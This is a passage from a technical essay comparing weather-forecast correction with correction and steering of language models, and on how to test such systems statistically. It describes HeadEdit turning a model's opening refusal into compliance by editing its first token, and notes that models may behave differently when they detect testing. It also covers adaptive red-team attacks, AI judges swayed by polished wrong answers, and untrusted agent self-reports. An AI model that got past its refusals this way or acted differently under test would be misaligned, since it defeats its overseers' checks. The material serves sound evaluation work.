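Small models can supply the missing reward. A developer takes a small model, trains a copy of it to behave well, and compares the two:

score of a token = log(large model's probability) + log(trained small model's probability / untrained small model's probability)

Dividing by the untrained small model's probability cancels the preferences the small model has because it is small and leaves what training changed. Suppose training raises the small model's probability for Canberra from 20% to 60%, and lowers Sydney from 60% to 30% and Melbourne from 20% to 10%. The ratios are 3 for Canberra and ½ for each of the other two. The large model gives Canberra 24%, Sydney 67% and Melbourne 9%. Multiplying these by the ratios and rescaling to total 100% gives Canberra 66%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 4%.

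Ding and colleagues apply such a ratio to short chunks of text. The large model generates several continuations, the small models score them, and a tree search keeps the highest-scoring ones. This raised Llama3-8B's reward score on a summarisation task from 1.89 to 2.19. The large model needs no retraining, but the quality of the guidance is limited by the small models' training, and the search, like best-of-N, can select text that the small models score too highly.

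### How corrections feed back into the text

Correcting a language model's choice of token changes all the activations and logits that come after it, because the model takes every token the system has picked as input. A MOS equation doesn't affect the next raw forecast, because the weather model doesn't use the corrected temperature and starts its next run from new observations.

HeadEdit, by He and colleagues, edits only the first token of each answer and relies on the model to continue from there. In one example, a user asked for quiet places suitable for a private moment, and Qwen's raw answer opened with "I'm unable to". With the edit, the answer opened with "When seeking". Because this opening wasn't a refusal, the model went on to give suggestions.

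If a system always picks the token with the highest logit, a correction has no effect on the text until it changes which token that is, and then the whole answer may change. The effect is therefore not proportional to the size of the correction. When the researchers tried a different steering method on Qwen at the same point, it changed the logits for every test prompt but changed none of the answers, because the same token always stayed on top.

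Mistakes carry forward in the same way. If a corrector wrongly replaces one token in a thousand, about 39% of 500-token answers will contain at least one wrong replacement, and the model will continue from it. *BackPlay* describes one remedy for diffusion language models, a corrector that periodically rechecks earlier tokens against the text that has since appeared around them, erases the most suspect ones and lets the model fill them in again. It temporarily exempts recently erased positions so that the system doesn't keep erasing and restoring the same token. To correct an earlier token, a model that writes from left to right would have to discard everything after it.

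A corrector may also have to handle text unlike anything in its training data. Kishore's module trained only on fixed answers, which were either correct or the base model's own wrong ones. In use, each prediction follows the text that the corrected system has written so far.

Some climate modellers face this problem because they put learned components inside a running simulation, where each output becomes part of the next input. *Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics* (2020) compares two replacements for part of a model's physics, a neural network and a random forest, which is a simpler method that averages past cases. The network was more accurate on stored data but made the simulation unstable, because it soon drifted into states that the training data did not cover. The random forest was probably safer because it cannot predict anything outside the range of its training data.

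Kwa, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model*, corrected a coarse climate model at every time step to make it behave more like a detailed one. The error in average rainfall fell by 13% to 21%, but the simulation developed new biases about as large as the old ones, including air that was too dry over the tropical rain belts. They then added a correction for wind, hoping it would help, but temperature errors grew quickly within the first seven days and the simulation eventually became unstable.

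Modellers take these risks because an internal correction can do more than one applied at the end. According to *Benefits of Deterministic and Stochastic Tendency Adjustments in a Climate Model* (2023), it can let a model produce weather patterns that it otherwise never would, which no adjustment to the finished output can do.

In the most detailed recent test, Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (*Batched NN 4D-Var*, 2026) put a network with 1.2 million weights inside the forecast model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and updated its correction every three hours of simulated time. They first trained it on a stored record of how far observations had shifted the model's state from its own short forecasts. In earlier tests on such records, a network of this kind explained about 25% of the variance in the temperature adjustments. Inside the running model, the network cut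 forecast errors by at most about 4%, and the benefit peaked after one to two days and then faded. The training had spread each accumulated error evenly over the time steps, although errors do not grow evenly, and had ignored how the model would respond to corrections.

Farchi and colleagues then trained the network with the forecast model running, using 2024 data in date order. In the best version, errors fell by more than 10% for some forecasts made during training, helped in part by observations taken after the forecasts' start times. But the longer the network trained, the worse its forecasts for 2025 became. The researchers fixed this by training on 2024 in random order and averaging the updates from eight periods at a time, and the forecasts for 2025 improved. They still had to switch off the correction in the tropics, where it made forecasts worse.

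Language models also have feedback between layers. Kishore tried adding the correction to the activations at layer 7, so it passed through 27 more frozen layers before reaching the logits. With only the first stage of training, this version got 30 of the 60 exam questions right. After preference training, it still got 30 right, but its accuracy on a sample of 30 MMLU questions was 13%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and it gave the same answer to every BoolQ question. This was a single run, and its logs are lost. If the result holds up, it shows that freezing the weights is not enough to protect a model's abilities, and that the exam score can stay the same despite the damage.

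Some internal corrections run safely. In *Retrofitting Earth System Models with Cadence-Limited Neural Operator Updates* (2025), learned corrections stayed stable through a five-year simulation, but only as weak, intermittent nudges, which limited how much of the persistent bias they could remove. *Machine learning for online sea ice bias correction within global ice-ocean simulations* (2023) describes a network that trained only on stored data and still reduced sea ice errors for five years without drifting. It improved further when its training included inputs from simulations it had already corrected. A language model's corrector could likewise train on text written by the corrected system, which Kishore's module never did.

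## Testing the corrected system on the cases that matter

The first step in testing a corrector is to run the same cases with it off and then on, and mark both outputs right or wrong. This step is the same whether the corrector adjusts a forecast, a finished answer or a logit.

### Counting repairs and damage separately

Each case has one of four outcomes. The corrector may make a wrong output right or a right output wrong, or it may leave either kind as it was. Here is an invented test of 1,000 answers, 50 of them about drug doses:

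| Outcome | Other questions | Drug doses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong made right | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| Right made wrong | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Wrong left wrong | 39 | 1 | 40 |
| Right left right | 837 | 36 | 873 |

Overall accuracy rises from 90.0% to 93.3%. But the corrector changes 27 correct answers to wrong ones, which make up 40% of the errors in the corrected output. Twelve of the 27 are about doses, where accuracy falls from 96% to 74%.

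The *recovery rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the corrector repairs, here 60%. The *harm rate* is the share of right outputs that it spoils, here 3%. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows how they determine the change in accuracy:

change = (1 − raw accuracy) × recovery rate − raw accuracy × harm rate

Zhang tested 29 open models that revised their own answers, with no separate corrector. Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems and Llama-3.1-70B on yes-or-no questions both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The harm rate, the share of right answers made wrong, was 19.1% for the smaller model and only 5.4% for the larger one. But the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points and the larger model's fell by 1.1, because the smaller model started with 17% of its answers right and the larger one with 89%. The more accurate the base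 model, the lower the harm rate has to be for revision to raise accuracy.

*Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) counts both the errors a corrector fixes in speech transcripts and the errors it introduces. Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed recordings and then corrected its own drafts. On medical dictation, correcting from the text alone lowered the word error rate by 0.88 percentage points, which could be due to chance, but introduced errors into 12.8% of the drafts that had none. In one case, "loss of hair" became "loss of hearing". When the model also received the audio, it introduced errors into only 2.3% of the error-free drafts, and the word error rate fell by about the same amount, 0.79 points. Some of the introduced errors were only differences in spelling conventions, and the two versions used different instructions, so the audio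 may not explain the whole difference.

Even the four counts can miss a harmful edit. In another recording, a speech recogniser wrote "oxyconosol" for oxiconazole, an antifungal drug, and the text-only corrector changed it to OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. Because both words are wrong, this edit is counted as "wrong left wrong". Testers should also read the edits in that group and grade them by how much harm they could do.

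### How correction can weaken extremes

A corrector that minimises average error tends to pull forecasts towards ordinary values. Suppose that when a weather model forecasts 20 mm of rain, 20 mm falls half the time, and otherwise the storm passes to one side and only 4 mm falls. Forecasting 20 mm gives an average squared error of 128. Forecasting 12 mm gives 64, even though 12 mm never falls. A corrector trained on squared error will learn to forecast 12 mm, so a warning system with a threshold of 15 mm will issue no warning for any of these storms, including those that bring 20 mm.

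Iwase and Takenawa (2026), in *Improvements to the post-processing of weather forecasts using machine learning*, measured this effect at 18 sites in Japan. Their corrector, a set of decision trees trained on squared error, cut the root-mean-square error of three-hour rainfall forecasts from 2.76 to 2.34 mm. The Japan Meteorological Agency's own correction reached only 2.73 mm. For rainfall of at least 15 mm, the ranking was reversed:

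| Forecast | Events caught | False alarms, as a share of warnings | Threat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 32% | 68% | 0.19 |
| Agency's correction | 36% | 66% | 0.21 |
| Trained on squared error | 14% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Trained with extra weight on heavy rain | 27% | 62% | 0.19 |

The threat score is the number of events caught divided by the total of events caught, events missed and false alarms. The corrector with the smaller average error gave fewer false alarms, but it forecast heavy rain only 28% as often as heavy rain fell. Giving heavy rain more weight in training recovered most of the loss.

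A probabilistic corrector can assign a 50% chance to 20 mm of rain instead of predicting a middle value, but it can still get the extremes wrong if its distribution has the wrong shape. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes a correction for European rainfall that passed the usual reliability checks but was badly miscalibrated for extreme amounts. Switching to a distribution designed for extremes fixed the problem.

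In studies of wind gusts and heat, correction also improved forecasts on average but not in every dangerous case. Pantillon, Lerch and colleagues studied European winter storms in *Forecasting wind gusts in winter storms using a calibrated convection-permitting ensemble*. According to *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021), correction helped overall in that study but failed for gusts from certain small-scale storm structures. In the Japanese heatwave that Inoue and Kawabata examined, correction improved the CRPS from 3.19 to 2.62 K, but the forecast peak was still too low.

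Rare dangerous faults may have just as little influence on a language model's corrector. If one training answer in 1,000 contains such a fault, leaving it uncorrected barely raises the corrector's average loss.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing a forecaster only on the days when heavy rain fell rewards exaggeration. Suppose heavy rain falls on 1 day in 100, and one forecaster states a 1% chance every day while another states 100%. On the rainy days alone, the second has a perfect Brier score of 0 and the first scores 0.98. Over all days, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.99.

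*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem and showed that it can make even an ideal forecast look bad. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, the paper compared the best possible forecast with one that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the best forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the biased one 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecast did better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35. Selecting the highest outcomes selects cases in which chance pushed the result up, so an ideal forecast will usually look too low.

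Selecting or weighting cases by their outcome causes the same problem in training. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) trained a corrector for UK winds with extra weight on cases in which strong winds occurred. On the strongest winds in the test data, its CRPS was 26.3% better than that of a corrector with standard training. But it predicted strong winds far too often, and its Brier score for whether strong winds would occur was 18% worse.

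The remedy is a *proper* scoring rule, one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. The CRPS is proper, and so is a version that looks only at values above a threshold τ:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ from τ to ∞ of (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

This score concentrates on extremes but still includes every day, so a forecaster who gives a high chance of a gale on a day that turns out calm gets a worse score.

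When Wessel and colleagues trained on the threshold-weighted score, with the threshold at the top 10% of wind speeds, that score improved by about 1.3% on average, but the ordinary CRPS worsened by 2.9% or 3.6%, depending on the distribution they used. Training on a mixture of the two scores kept most of the gain and worsened the CRPS by less than 2%.

More flexible correctors may avoid much of this trade-off. Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, found a strong trade-off between accuracy at high and lower wind speeds for linear correctors of Dutch wind forecasts. Neural networks with a carefully tuned weighting improved forecasts above 12 metres per second with no noticeable loss below that speed. Above 17 metres per second, however, a linear corrector trained only on extremes still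 did best.

If an AI safety test contains only harmful requests, a corrector that turns every answer into a refusal gets a perfect score, just as a forecaster who always predicts rain does on a test that contains only rainy days. The test also needs harmless requests, including some that look risky. Testers can safely group cases by anything known before the outcome, such as the topic of the request. For example, *Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning* (2024) groups days by the raw forecast and finds that temperature correctors do worse when that forecast is unusually high or low for the season.

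### How much a clean test proves

Harmful behaviour may be so rare that a test finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To get the bound down to 1 in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AI safety tests. A system that passes all 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench has a bound of 0.57%, so it could still fail 5,700 times a day if it received a million such prompts daily. One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4,700 tests to reach 1 in 1,000.

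It is even harder to show that a corrector has made a rare failure rarer. Suppose the raw system fails once in 1,000 cases and the corrector may have halved that rate. A run of 520 tests without a failure is 77% as likely if the corrector did nothing as if it halved the rate, so the result is almost no evidence. By Kaur's formula, it takes about 4,600 clean tests to provide ten-to-one evidence for the halved rate over the original. A system with the halved rate would get through that many tests without a failure only one time in ten. It is usually more practical to measure the recovery rate on a collection of the raw system's known failures and the harm rate on ordinary cases.

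The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. A clean result on short English questions gives no bound for long documents or other languages. The base model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so even realistic questions can give a misleading result.

The tests must also be independent. If 3,000 tests consist of 300 questions in ten wordings each, and the wordings of a question always pass or fail together, the bound is 1 in 100. Repeated attempts at one task raise a similar problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' published results. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. Neither number can simply serve as n in the formula. A published rate of 0% gives no bound without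 the number of tests, and it may be a small rate rounded down.

Repeating a prompt is still useful because a language model may answer it safely on one run and harmfully on the next. If a prompt draws a harmful answer one time in 20, a single run will miss it 95% of the time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) finds that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the majority verdict from 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that failures occurred even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make answers as predictable as possible. A tester with a budget of 3,000 runs should use 3,000 different questions to bound the overall failure rate, but should run a particular dangerous prompt many times to find out whether it ever draws a harmful answer.

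The bound is least useful when users search for failures. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a skilled attacker will learn from each refusal. Testers therefore have to attack the system themselves. Kaur gives the example of an attack that works on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the halved-rate example. But an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence when it fails. Testers therefore need to measure both success rates by trying the attack on some systems known to be safe and others known to be unsafe.

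### What a held-out test needs

**New questions.** The test questions should cover facts and situations absent from the training data, unlike Kishore's exam questions and their rewordings. The safest approach is to set aside whole topics or sources before training begins. Hakvoort and colleagues, for example, split their data by winter. The top 1% of wind speeds began at 16.3 metres per second in one winter and 13.3 in the next. A test on the calmer winter alone would have included few severe gales, so testers should also check that the held-out data contain enough of the cases that matter.

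Artificial test cases can mislead too. Kudryavtsev and colleagues included 2,260 recordings of computer-generated speech, and 79% of the draft transcripts for these were already perfect. Text-only correction raised the word error rate by 2.78 points on these recordings but lowered it slightly on natural ones. The test should therefore have about the same mix of right and wrong outputs as real use.

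**Unfamiliar base models.** The harm rate depends on which model produced the output being corrected. On the same audiobook recordings, Gemini's text-only correction introduced errors into 16.3% of its own error-free drafts but 4.0% of the error-free transcripts from a separate speech recogniser, though the instructions also differed. The test should include answers from base models that were not used in the corrector's training, at least one of which is stronger than the models that were. Testers should report the four counts separately for each model.

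Long conversations need their own tests because small risks add up. If each turn has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, a 50-turn conversation has a 4.9% chance of at least one failure. The real figure could be higher, since the model reads its earlier mistakes when it writes later turns. To bound the failure rate per conversation at 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure, not 3,000 turns. The corrected system must also write its whole side of each test conversation, because adding one turn to a stored transcript would leave out the effect of its earlier corrections.

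**Agent tasks.** The tester should check what happened to the files, accounts and messages in a sealed test environment rather than rely on the agent's own report. The four kinds of task that Yang and colleagues used in 2026 are a good starting point because they reveal both unsafe actions and needless refusals.

### Checking the AI judge

Few testers can read thousands of answers, so they often use a language model to mark them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how the judge's mistakes distort the result. If the judge accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, then:

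share marked right = a × true accuracy + b × (1 − true accuracy)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a corrector raises true accuracy from 60% to 70%, the accuracy measured by the judge rises from 66% to 72%, so a ten-point gain appears as six. Testers can estimate the two acceptance rates from a sample of answers that people have marked, then use them to calculate true accuracy from measured accuracy.

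Testers need separate samples of the raw and the corrected output to measure the judge's error rates on each. Suppose the corrector fixes no errors and only makes wrong answers more convincing, so the judge accepts 50% of them instead of 30%. True accuracy stays at 60%, but reported accuracy rises from 66% to 74%, a larger apparent gain than the real improvement produced. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore asks testers to justify using one set of error rates for several models.

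A direct way to check a judge is to add something irrelevant to an answer and see whether the verdict changes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after such a change. For correctors, length and polish are important to vary, because rewriting an answer often changes both.

When failures are rare, most of a judge's flags can be false alarms, as with a monitor, so people need to review every flag. The judge's misses also weaken a clean result. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers after n clean tests is 3.75/n instead of 3/n, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,750 clean tests.

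## What a model upgrade does to a weather correction

A test result applies only to the version of the base model that produced the test cases. Weather services keep upgrading their models, and after each upgrade the old corrector has to correct errors that were not in its training data.

Suppose a model's temperature forecasts are 2°F too warm on average, with a random error of 3°F around that bias, and a corrector subtracts 2 degrees. A better model then replaces the old one. It has no bias and a random error of only 2.5°F, but the corrector still subtracts 2 degrees. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the random error:

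| Forecast | Bias | Random error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, raw | +2 | 3 | 13 |
| Old model, corrected | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| New model, raw | 0 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| New model, old corrector | −2 | 2.5 | 10.25 |

The error of the raw forecasts has more than halved, yet the forecasts that users receive have become worse.

In general, the old corrector leaves a bias equal to the new model's bias minus the old model's:

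mean squared error = (new bias − old bias)² + (new random error)²

In this example, the smaller random error makes up for a shift in bias of up to about 1.7°F. With a larger shift, users are worse off than before the upgrade. The old corrector is worse than no corrector if the new bias is closer to zero than to the old bias, which here means below 1°F. With a new bias of 1.5°F, the old corrector would still reduce the error from 8.5 to 6.5.

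The formula uses the change in bias, so it applies whether the upgrade made the raw forecasts better or worse. *Evaluating Global Forecast System (GFS) Model Biases Relative to Upgrade Implementations* describes both kinds of change in the main US global model. Over ten years, upgrades greatly reduced a cold bias in the Northwest, but a warm bias in the Southern Plains grew after two of them. An old equation for a station in the Northwest would raise the forecast temperature too much, and one for the Southern Plains would not lower it enough. Corrected forecasts would therefore be too warm in both regions.

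### Why the old coefficients stop fitting

Most correctors also stretch or shrink the forecast's swings. Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2019), in *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*, derive what a model change does to a correction of this kind. They use a variant of MOS that allows for errors in both the forecasts and the observations:

corrected forecast = α + βy

β = σx / σy

α = mean(x) − β × mean(y)

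Here y is the raw forecast, x is the observation, and σy and σx are their standard deviations over past cases. The slope β gives the corrected forecasts the same spread as the observations, and α then gives them the same mean. If an upgrade shifts only the mean forecast, β stays right and α is wrong by β times the shift. If it changes the spread, β is wrong and α usually is too, because α is computed from β.

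Suppose observed temperatures at a station have a mean of 50°F and a standard deviation of 10°F, while the old model's forecasts have a mean of 52°F and a standard deviation of 8°F. Then β is 1.25 and α is −15. The new model's forecasts have the same mean and standard deviation as the observations, so they need no correction. The old equation lowers a forecast of 30°F to 22.5°F, leaves 60°F unchanged and raises 70°F to 72.5°F. The corrected forecasts are 2.5°F too cold on average, and 7.5°F too cold on the coldest days, when the new model forecasts 30°F.

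In an ordinary model output statistics (MOS) regression, the slope is the correlation between forecasts and observations multiplied by the ratio of the observations' standard deviation to the forecasts'. If an upgrade raises the correlation, the slope needs to be steeper, even if the forecasts' mean and spread have not changed. Keeping the old slope leaves the corrected forecasts too close to the long-term average and loses part of the improvement.

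Demaeyer and Vannitsem's simplest example also shows how the damage depends on lead time. Both versions of their model start from a perfect observation, so neither needs correcting at first. The two versions then drift towards different averages and need increasingly different correction coefficients. An old correction may therefore be nearly right for tomorrow's forecast but badly wrong for next week's. Real upgrades can also change how the model estimates the starting state, and then the old correction may harm even the shortest forecasts.

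### The 2001 upgrade and the snow error

In spring 2001, the developers of the global model prepared an upgrade. A new set of MOS equations had then been in use in the United States for about a year. The upgrade changed how the model handled clouds and convection, and how it positioned hurricanes in its starting state. Before the switch, the developers ran the new version beside the old one, which is called a *parallel run*. Erickson and colleagues fed the new version's output into the existing MOS equations and compared the results with the official MOS forecasts.

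For March 2001, the maximum and minimum temperatures from the new version were about 2°F cooler at most lead times, and less accurate. Forecasts of rain and cloud did not get worse. The Meteorological Development Laboratory (MDL), which maintains the equations, called the temperature biases "suspiciously bad" in *Impact of May 15, 2001 changes to the AVN/MRF model* (2001). MDL told the modellers, who found a mistake in the code for snow albedo, the share of sunlight that snow reflects. If a model's snow reflects too much sunlight, the ground and the air above it stay too cold.

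The old equations helped expose this mistake because the laboratory knew how they performed on the old model. But they could not have shown on their own that the new model was at fault. Corrected forecasts become 2°F cooler whether the new model is too cold or has lost a warm bias that the equations still subtract. To tell these cases apart, someone has to compare the raw forecasts with observations.

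The modellers fixed the code on April 14 and reran February's forecasts with the repaired version. The bias of the MOS temperatures changed from about 1°F too warm to 0.5°F too cool, and their average error fell slightly. In Alaska, the forecasts became 1.5°F too cool, and errors grew at lead times beyond five days. MDL also tested forecasts made after April 14 and found that the error in maximum temperatures rose by as much as 0.5°F, while minimum temperatures were about as accurate as before. The cooling had helped in February because the official forecasts were too warm then. MDL considered its samples too small to predict whether MOS would become more or less accurate overall.

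The service began using the upgrade on May 16 despite the remaining cold bias. It judged that removing false alarms for tropical storms and improving forecasts of the tropical circulation mattered more. The decision was defensible for the base model, which has many users, but it left people who relied on MOS with poorer forecasts of daytime temperature.

The laboratory had expected model changes and tried to limit their effects by smoothing the model's fields before using them as predictors, and by adding long-term frequencies of several kinds of weather at each station. It also kept the model's own forecasts of temperature and dew point near the ground. These are among the best predictors of what a station will measure, but they are sensitive to upgrades. When Erickson and colleagues compared the two model versions directly, they found nearly identical temperatures at the start of each run.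 Within 24 hours the new version was cooler, and it stayed cooler for the rest of the forecast.

A change of resolution soon afterwards did almost no harm. MDL tested it from December 13, 2001, to March 15, 2002, and found nearly identical errors in temperature and rain forecasts from the old and new versions. MDL stored every forecast on the same coarse grid to protect the equations from this kind of change, and that may have helped here.

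Testers can't tell from the type of upgrade whether it is safe, though. Before the model's resolution increased again in July 2010, the laboratory ran its existing equations on the new version from June 14 to July 14, as described in MDL's *GFS MOS Parallel Evaluation 2010*. A summer test cannot reveal a fault that appears only in winter. In 2011, the National Weather Service changed the model again to deal with problems the 2010 upgrade had introduced, including a larger warm bias near the ground over land.

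In another case, the modellers found the mistake only after the upgrade. After reports that recent forecasts were too cold and too moist, they traced the problem to wrong land-surface tables introduced in the model's last major upgrade. The National Weather Service reported that correcting the tables in September 2012 removed both biases in the warm season. It also reported that the MOS temperature and dew point forecasts improved when the laboratory ran the equations on the repaired model, so the equations had not fully corrected the error. They had probably been fitted mostly to forecasts made before the mistake, and so contained no correction for it.

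### The 2006 replacement of the Eta model

In June 2006, the US service replaced its regional model, called Eta, with one of a different design. It also replaced the system that estimated the starting state. Antolik and Baker report what happened when their laboratory applied the Eta equations to the new model's forecasts for March to May 2006, at 335 stations:

| Forecast | Type of equation | Effect of the new model |
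|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One per station | Mean absolute error up by as much as 0.5°F |
| Dew point | One per station | Error less affected, bias clearly improved |
| Chance of rain | Pooled across stations | Brier score changed by no more than about 5% |

The temperature forecasts lost up to 25% of their accuracy at the shortest lead times. Errors are normally smallest there, so any given increase is proportionally larger. The service kept a version of the old model running to supply the old equations until replacements were ready.

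The loss may have been even larger relative to a freshly fitted corrector. The developers had fitted the Eta equations to a much earlier version of Eta, which probably differed a good deal from the final one, so the test compared an outdated correction on the old model with the same correction on the new one.

Antolik and Baker say temperature and rain differ partly because pooled equations are less sensitive to local changes in the model. They add that the equations for temperature and dew point rely more on the model's lowest levels, which upgrades usually change the most.

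This test cannot separate the two explanations, because the forecasts with pooled equations also tended to depend less on the lowest levels. The dew point equations share their predictors with the temperature equations, but only the temperature forecasts deteriorated badly, which suggests that single-station equations are not always fragile. Antolik and Baker suggest that the new model may have forecast moisture better, or that the improvement in bias was a coincidence of one spring's weather, and they did not treat the improvement as a reason to trust the old dew point equations.

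The 5% figure for rain may also be a bigger loss than it sounds. If forecasting the long-term frequency of rain every day gives a Brier score of 0.10 and MOS scores 0.08, a 5% rise would take MOS to 0.084 and remove a fifth of its advantage.

Antolik and Baker expect equations with several predictors to be more robust, because the other predictors partly offset a change in one of them. This works best when an upgrade affects only one predictor. In 2001, temperatures at several levels of the model became cooler together, so the other predictors could offset little of the change. Antolik and Baker also expect old equations to keep working when an upgrade reduces only the random errors. This holds in the opening example, where the old corrector would have brought the mean squared error down to 6.25 if the new model had kept its 2°F bias.

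### Evidence from more recent upgrades

The US global model later received a new dynamical core, the part of the program that calculates how air moves. In *Verifying the Impact of the FV3-GFS Upgrade on LAMP Statistical Guidance*, Venteicher, Ghirardelli and Samplatsky tested its effect on LAMP, a corrector for aviation forecasts. Every hour, LAMP combines recent observations, MOS and model output to forecast the next 25 hours. The researchers ran LAMP on the old and new models for January to June 2018 and checked most of the forecasts at 1,444 stations.

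Corrected forecasts from the new model were cooler and drier. In the cool season this made temperature forecasts more accurate on average, because LAMP's had been too warm. In the warm season LAMP had no such warm bias, and the new model introduced a cold bias that exceeded 1°F at some lead times. Forecasts of visibility, cloud height, thunderstorms and lightning barely changed. LAMP is an easy case because observations influence its forecasts most in the first few hours, and the model matters more only later.

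The cool-season forecasts improved because LAMP's warm bias and the new model's cold bias partly cancelled out. Yang (2020) lists an excessive winter cold bias among the faults of GFS v15, the first version with the new core, and describes it as a problem for the next version to address. Fixing that bias would tend to make forecasts from the old LAMP equations too warm again.

Venteicher and colleagues found much smaller changes in mean absolute error than in bias. Random error hides much of a shift of this size. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3°F, a 1°F bias raises the mean absolute error only from 2.39°F to 2.53°F. A service that tracked only this average might dismiss the increase as chance, even if its forecasts ran too cold at every airport it covered.

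The next version, v16, went into service in March 2021. The old temperature, dew point and wind equations stayed in use until June 2023, when MOS equations fitted only to forecasts from the new core replaced them, according to Perfater (2023), in *Changes to the GFS-based Model Output Statistics (MOS) Guidance*.

*Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses longer records, from Germany, to examine eight correctors for wind gusts. The correctors were trained on forecasts from 2010 to 2015 and then left unchanged until 2023. In that time, three major updates to the weather model, in 2017, 2018 and 2021, drastically changed its systematic errors. The researchers kept a running list of the forecasts that could still be the best, removing a forecast when the evidence against its average score became strong enough and restoring it if that evidence later weakened.

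When results were averaged over 166 stations, the raw ensemble dropped off the list first, and two neural networks stayed on it throughout. The list was less stable at individual stations. At 55 of them, correctors that had dropped off returned towards the end of the period, and at another 55, at least one corrector repeatedly left and returned. The typical list grew longer after the 2021 update, which means it had become harder to tell which corrector was best. In the final year, one of the two leading networks dropped off the list at some stations.

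This is encouraging for old correctors, but it does not show that all of them still improved on the raw forecasts after 2021. The list is based on average scores since 2016, so a corrector with a strong early record could do badly for some time before its average showed it. The comparison also included no corrector trained on the newer versions, so it cannot show how much accuracy the old correctors lost because of the updates.

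A related German study suggests that different versions of a model can have much in common. In *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024) trained one network on 17 months of forecasts from the model introduced in 2021. They trained another on forecasts going back to March 2017, with extra inputs that marked the model version. The second network did slightly better on forecasts for July 2022 to June 2023. If the older versions had made entirely different errors, their forecasts should have been of little use. However, both networks had trained on the new model, so this comparison did not test a corrector left in place after an upgrade.

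Old data also did no harm in *Tropospheric Ducting Prediction based on GFS Model Data at Inyarrimanha Ilgari Bundara* (2026), which uses weather forecasts to predict when the atmosphere will carry distant radio signals to an Australian observatory. Adding GFS v15 forecasts to v16 training data improved AUC by a median of only 0.004 across 25 radio channels and made no channel significantly worse. AUC measures only ranking, so this result is weak evidence about whether the two versions had the same bias.

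Even correctors that keep adding recent cases to their training data often get worse for a while after a model change, according to the review *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020). The effect varies considerably with the weather variable and the circumstances.

*DeepMedcast* (2024) describes a neural network that takes two differing weather forecasts and generates one in between. Its developers trained it on a single Japanese model, and it also worked on a finer version of that model and on several others, including two AI weather models. Most learned correctors would need retraining after a change of model because they have learned one model's errors. DeepMedcast does not learn a model's errors, so it has no correction to go out of date, but it also cannot remove a bias that both of its inputs share.

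### Changing the number of ensemble members

A corrector can also fail when the weather model stays the same and only the number of forecasts in the ensemble changes. Developers often train correctors on small ensembles, because rerunning a model for decades of past dates takes a lot of computing, and then apply them to larger ones. Roberts (2026) tested whether the correctors still work when developers do this, in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*.

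The trouble starts with the training score, a version of the CRPS adjusted for small ensembles:

score = average distance from members to observation − ½ × average distance between pairs of members

A lower score is better, and the score improves when members are close to the observation and also when they are far from one another. If the members are independent draws from one distribution, these two effects balance, and an ensemble with the right spread gets the best expected score, whatever its size. The effects no longer balance when a corrector adjusts each member based on the others.

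Roberts demonstrates this with a simple corrector that multiplies the ensemble mean by b and each member's distance from that mean by c. The raw ensemble in the example is already sound, so the right values are b = 1 and c = 1. The predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather have equal variance. Minimising the score gives these values instead:

| Members | b | c | Spread relative to error | Score (raw ensemble: 0.564) |
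|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.37 | 2.45 | 0.446 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 0.556 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.564 |

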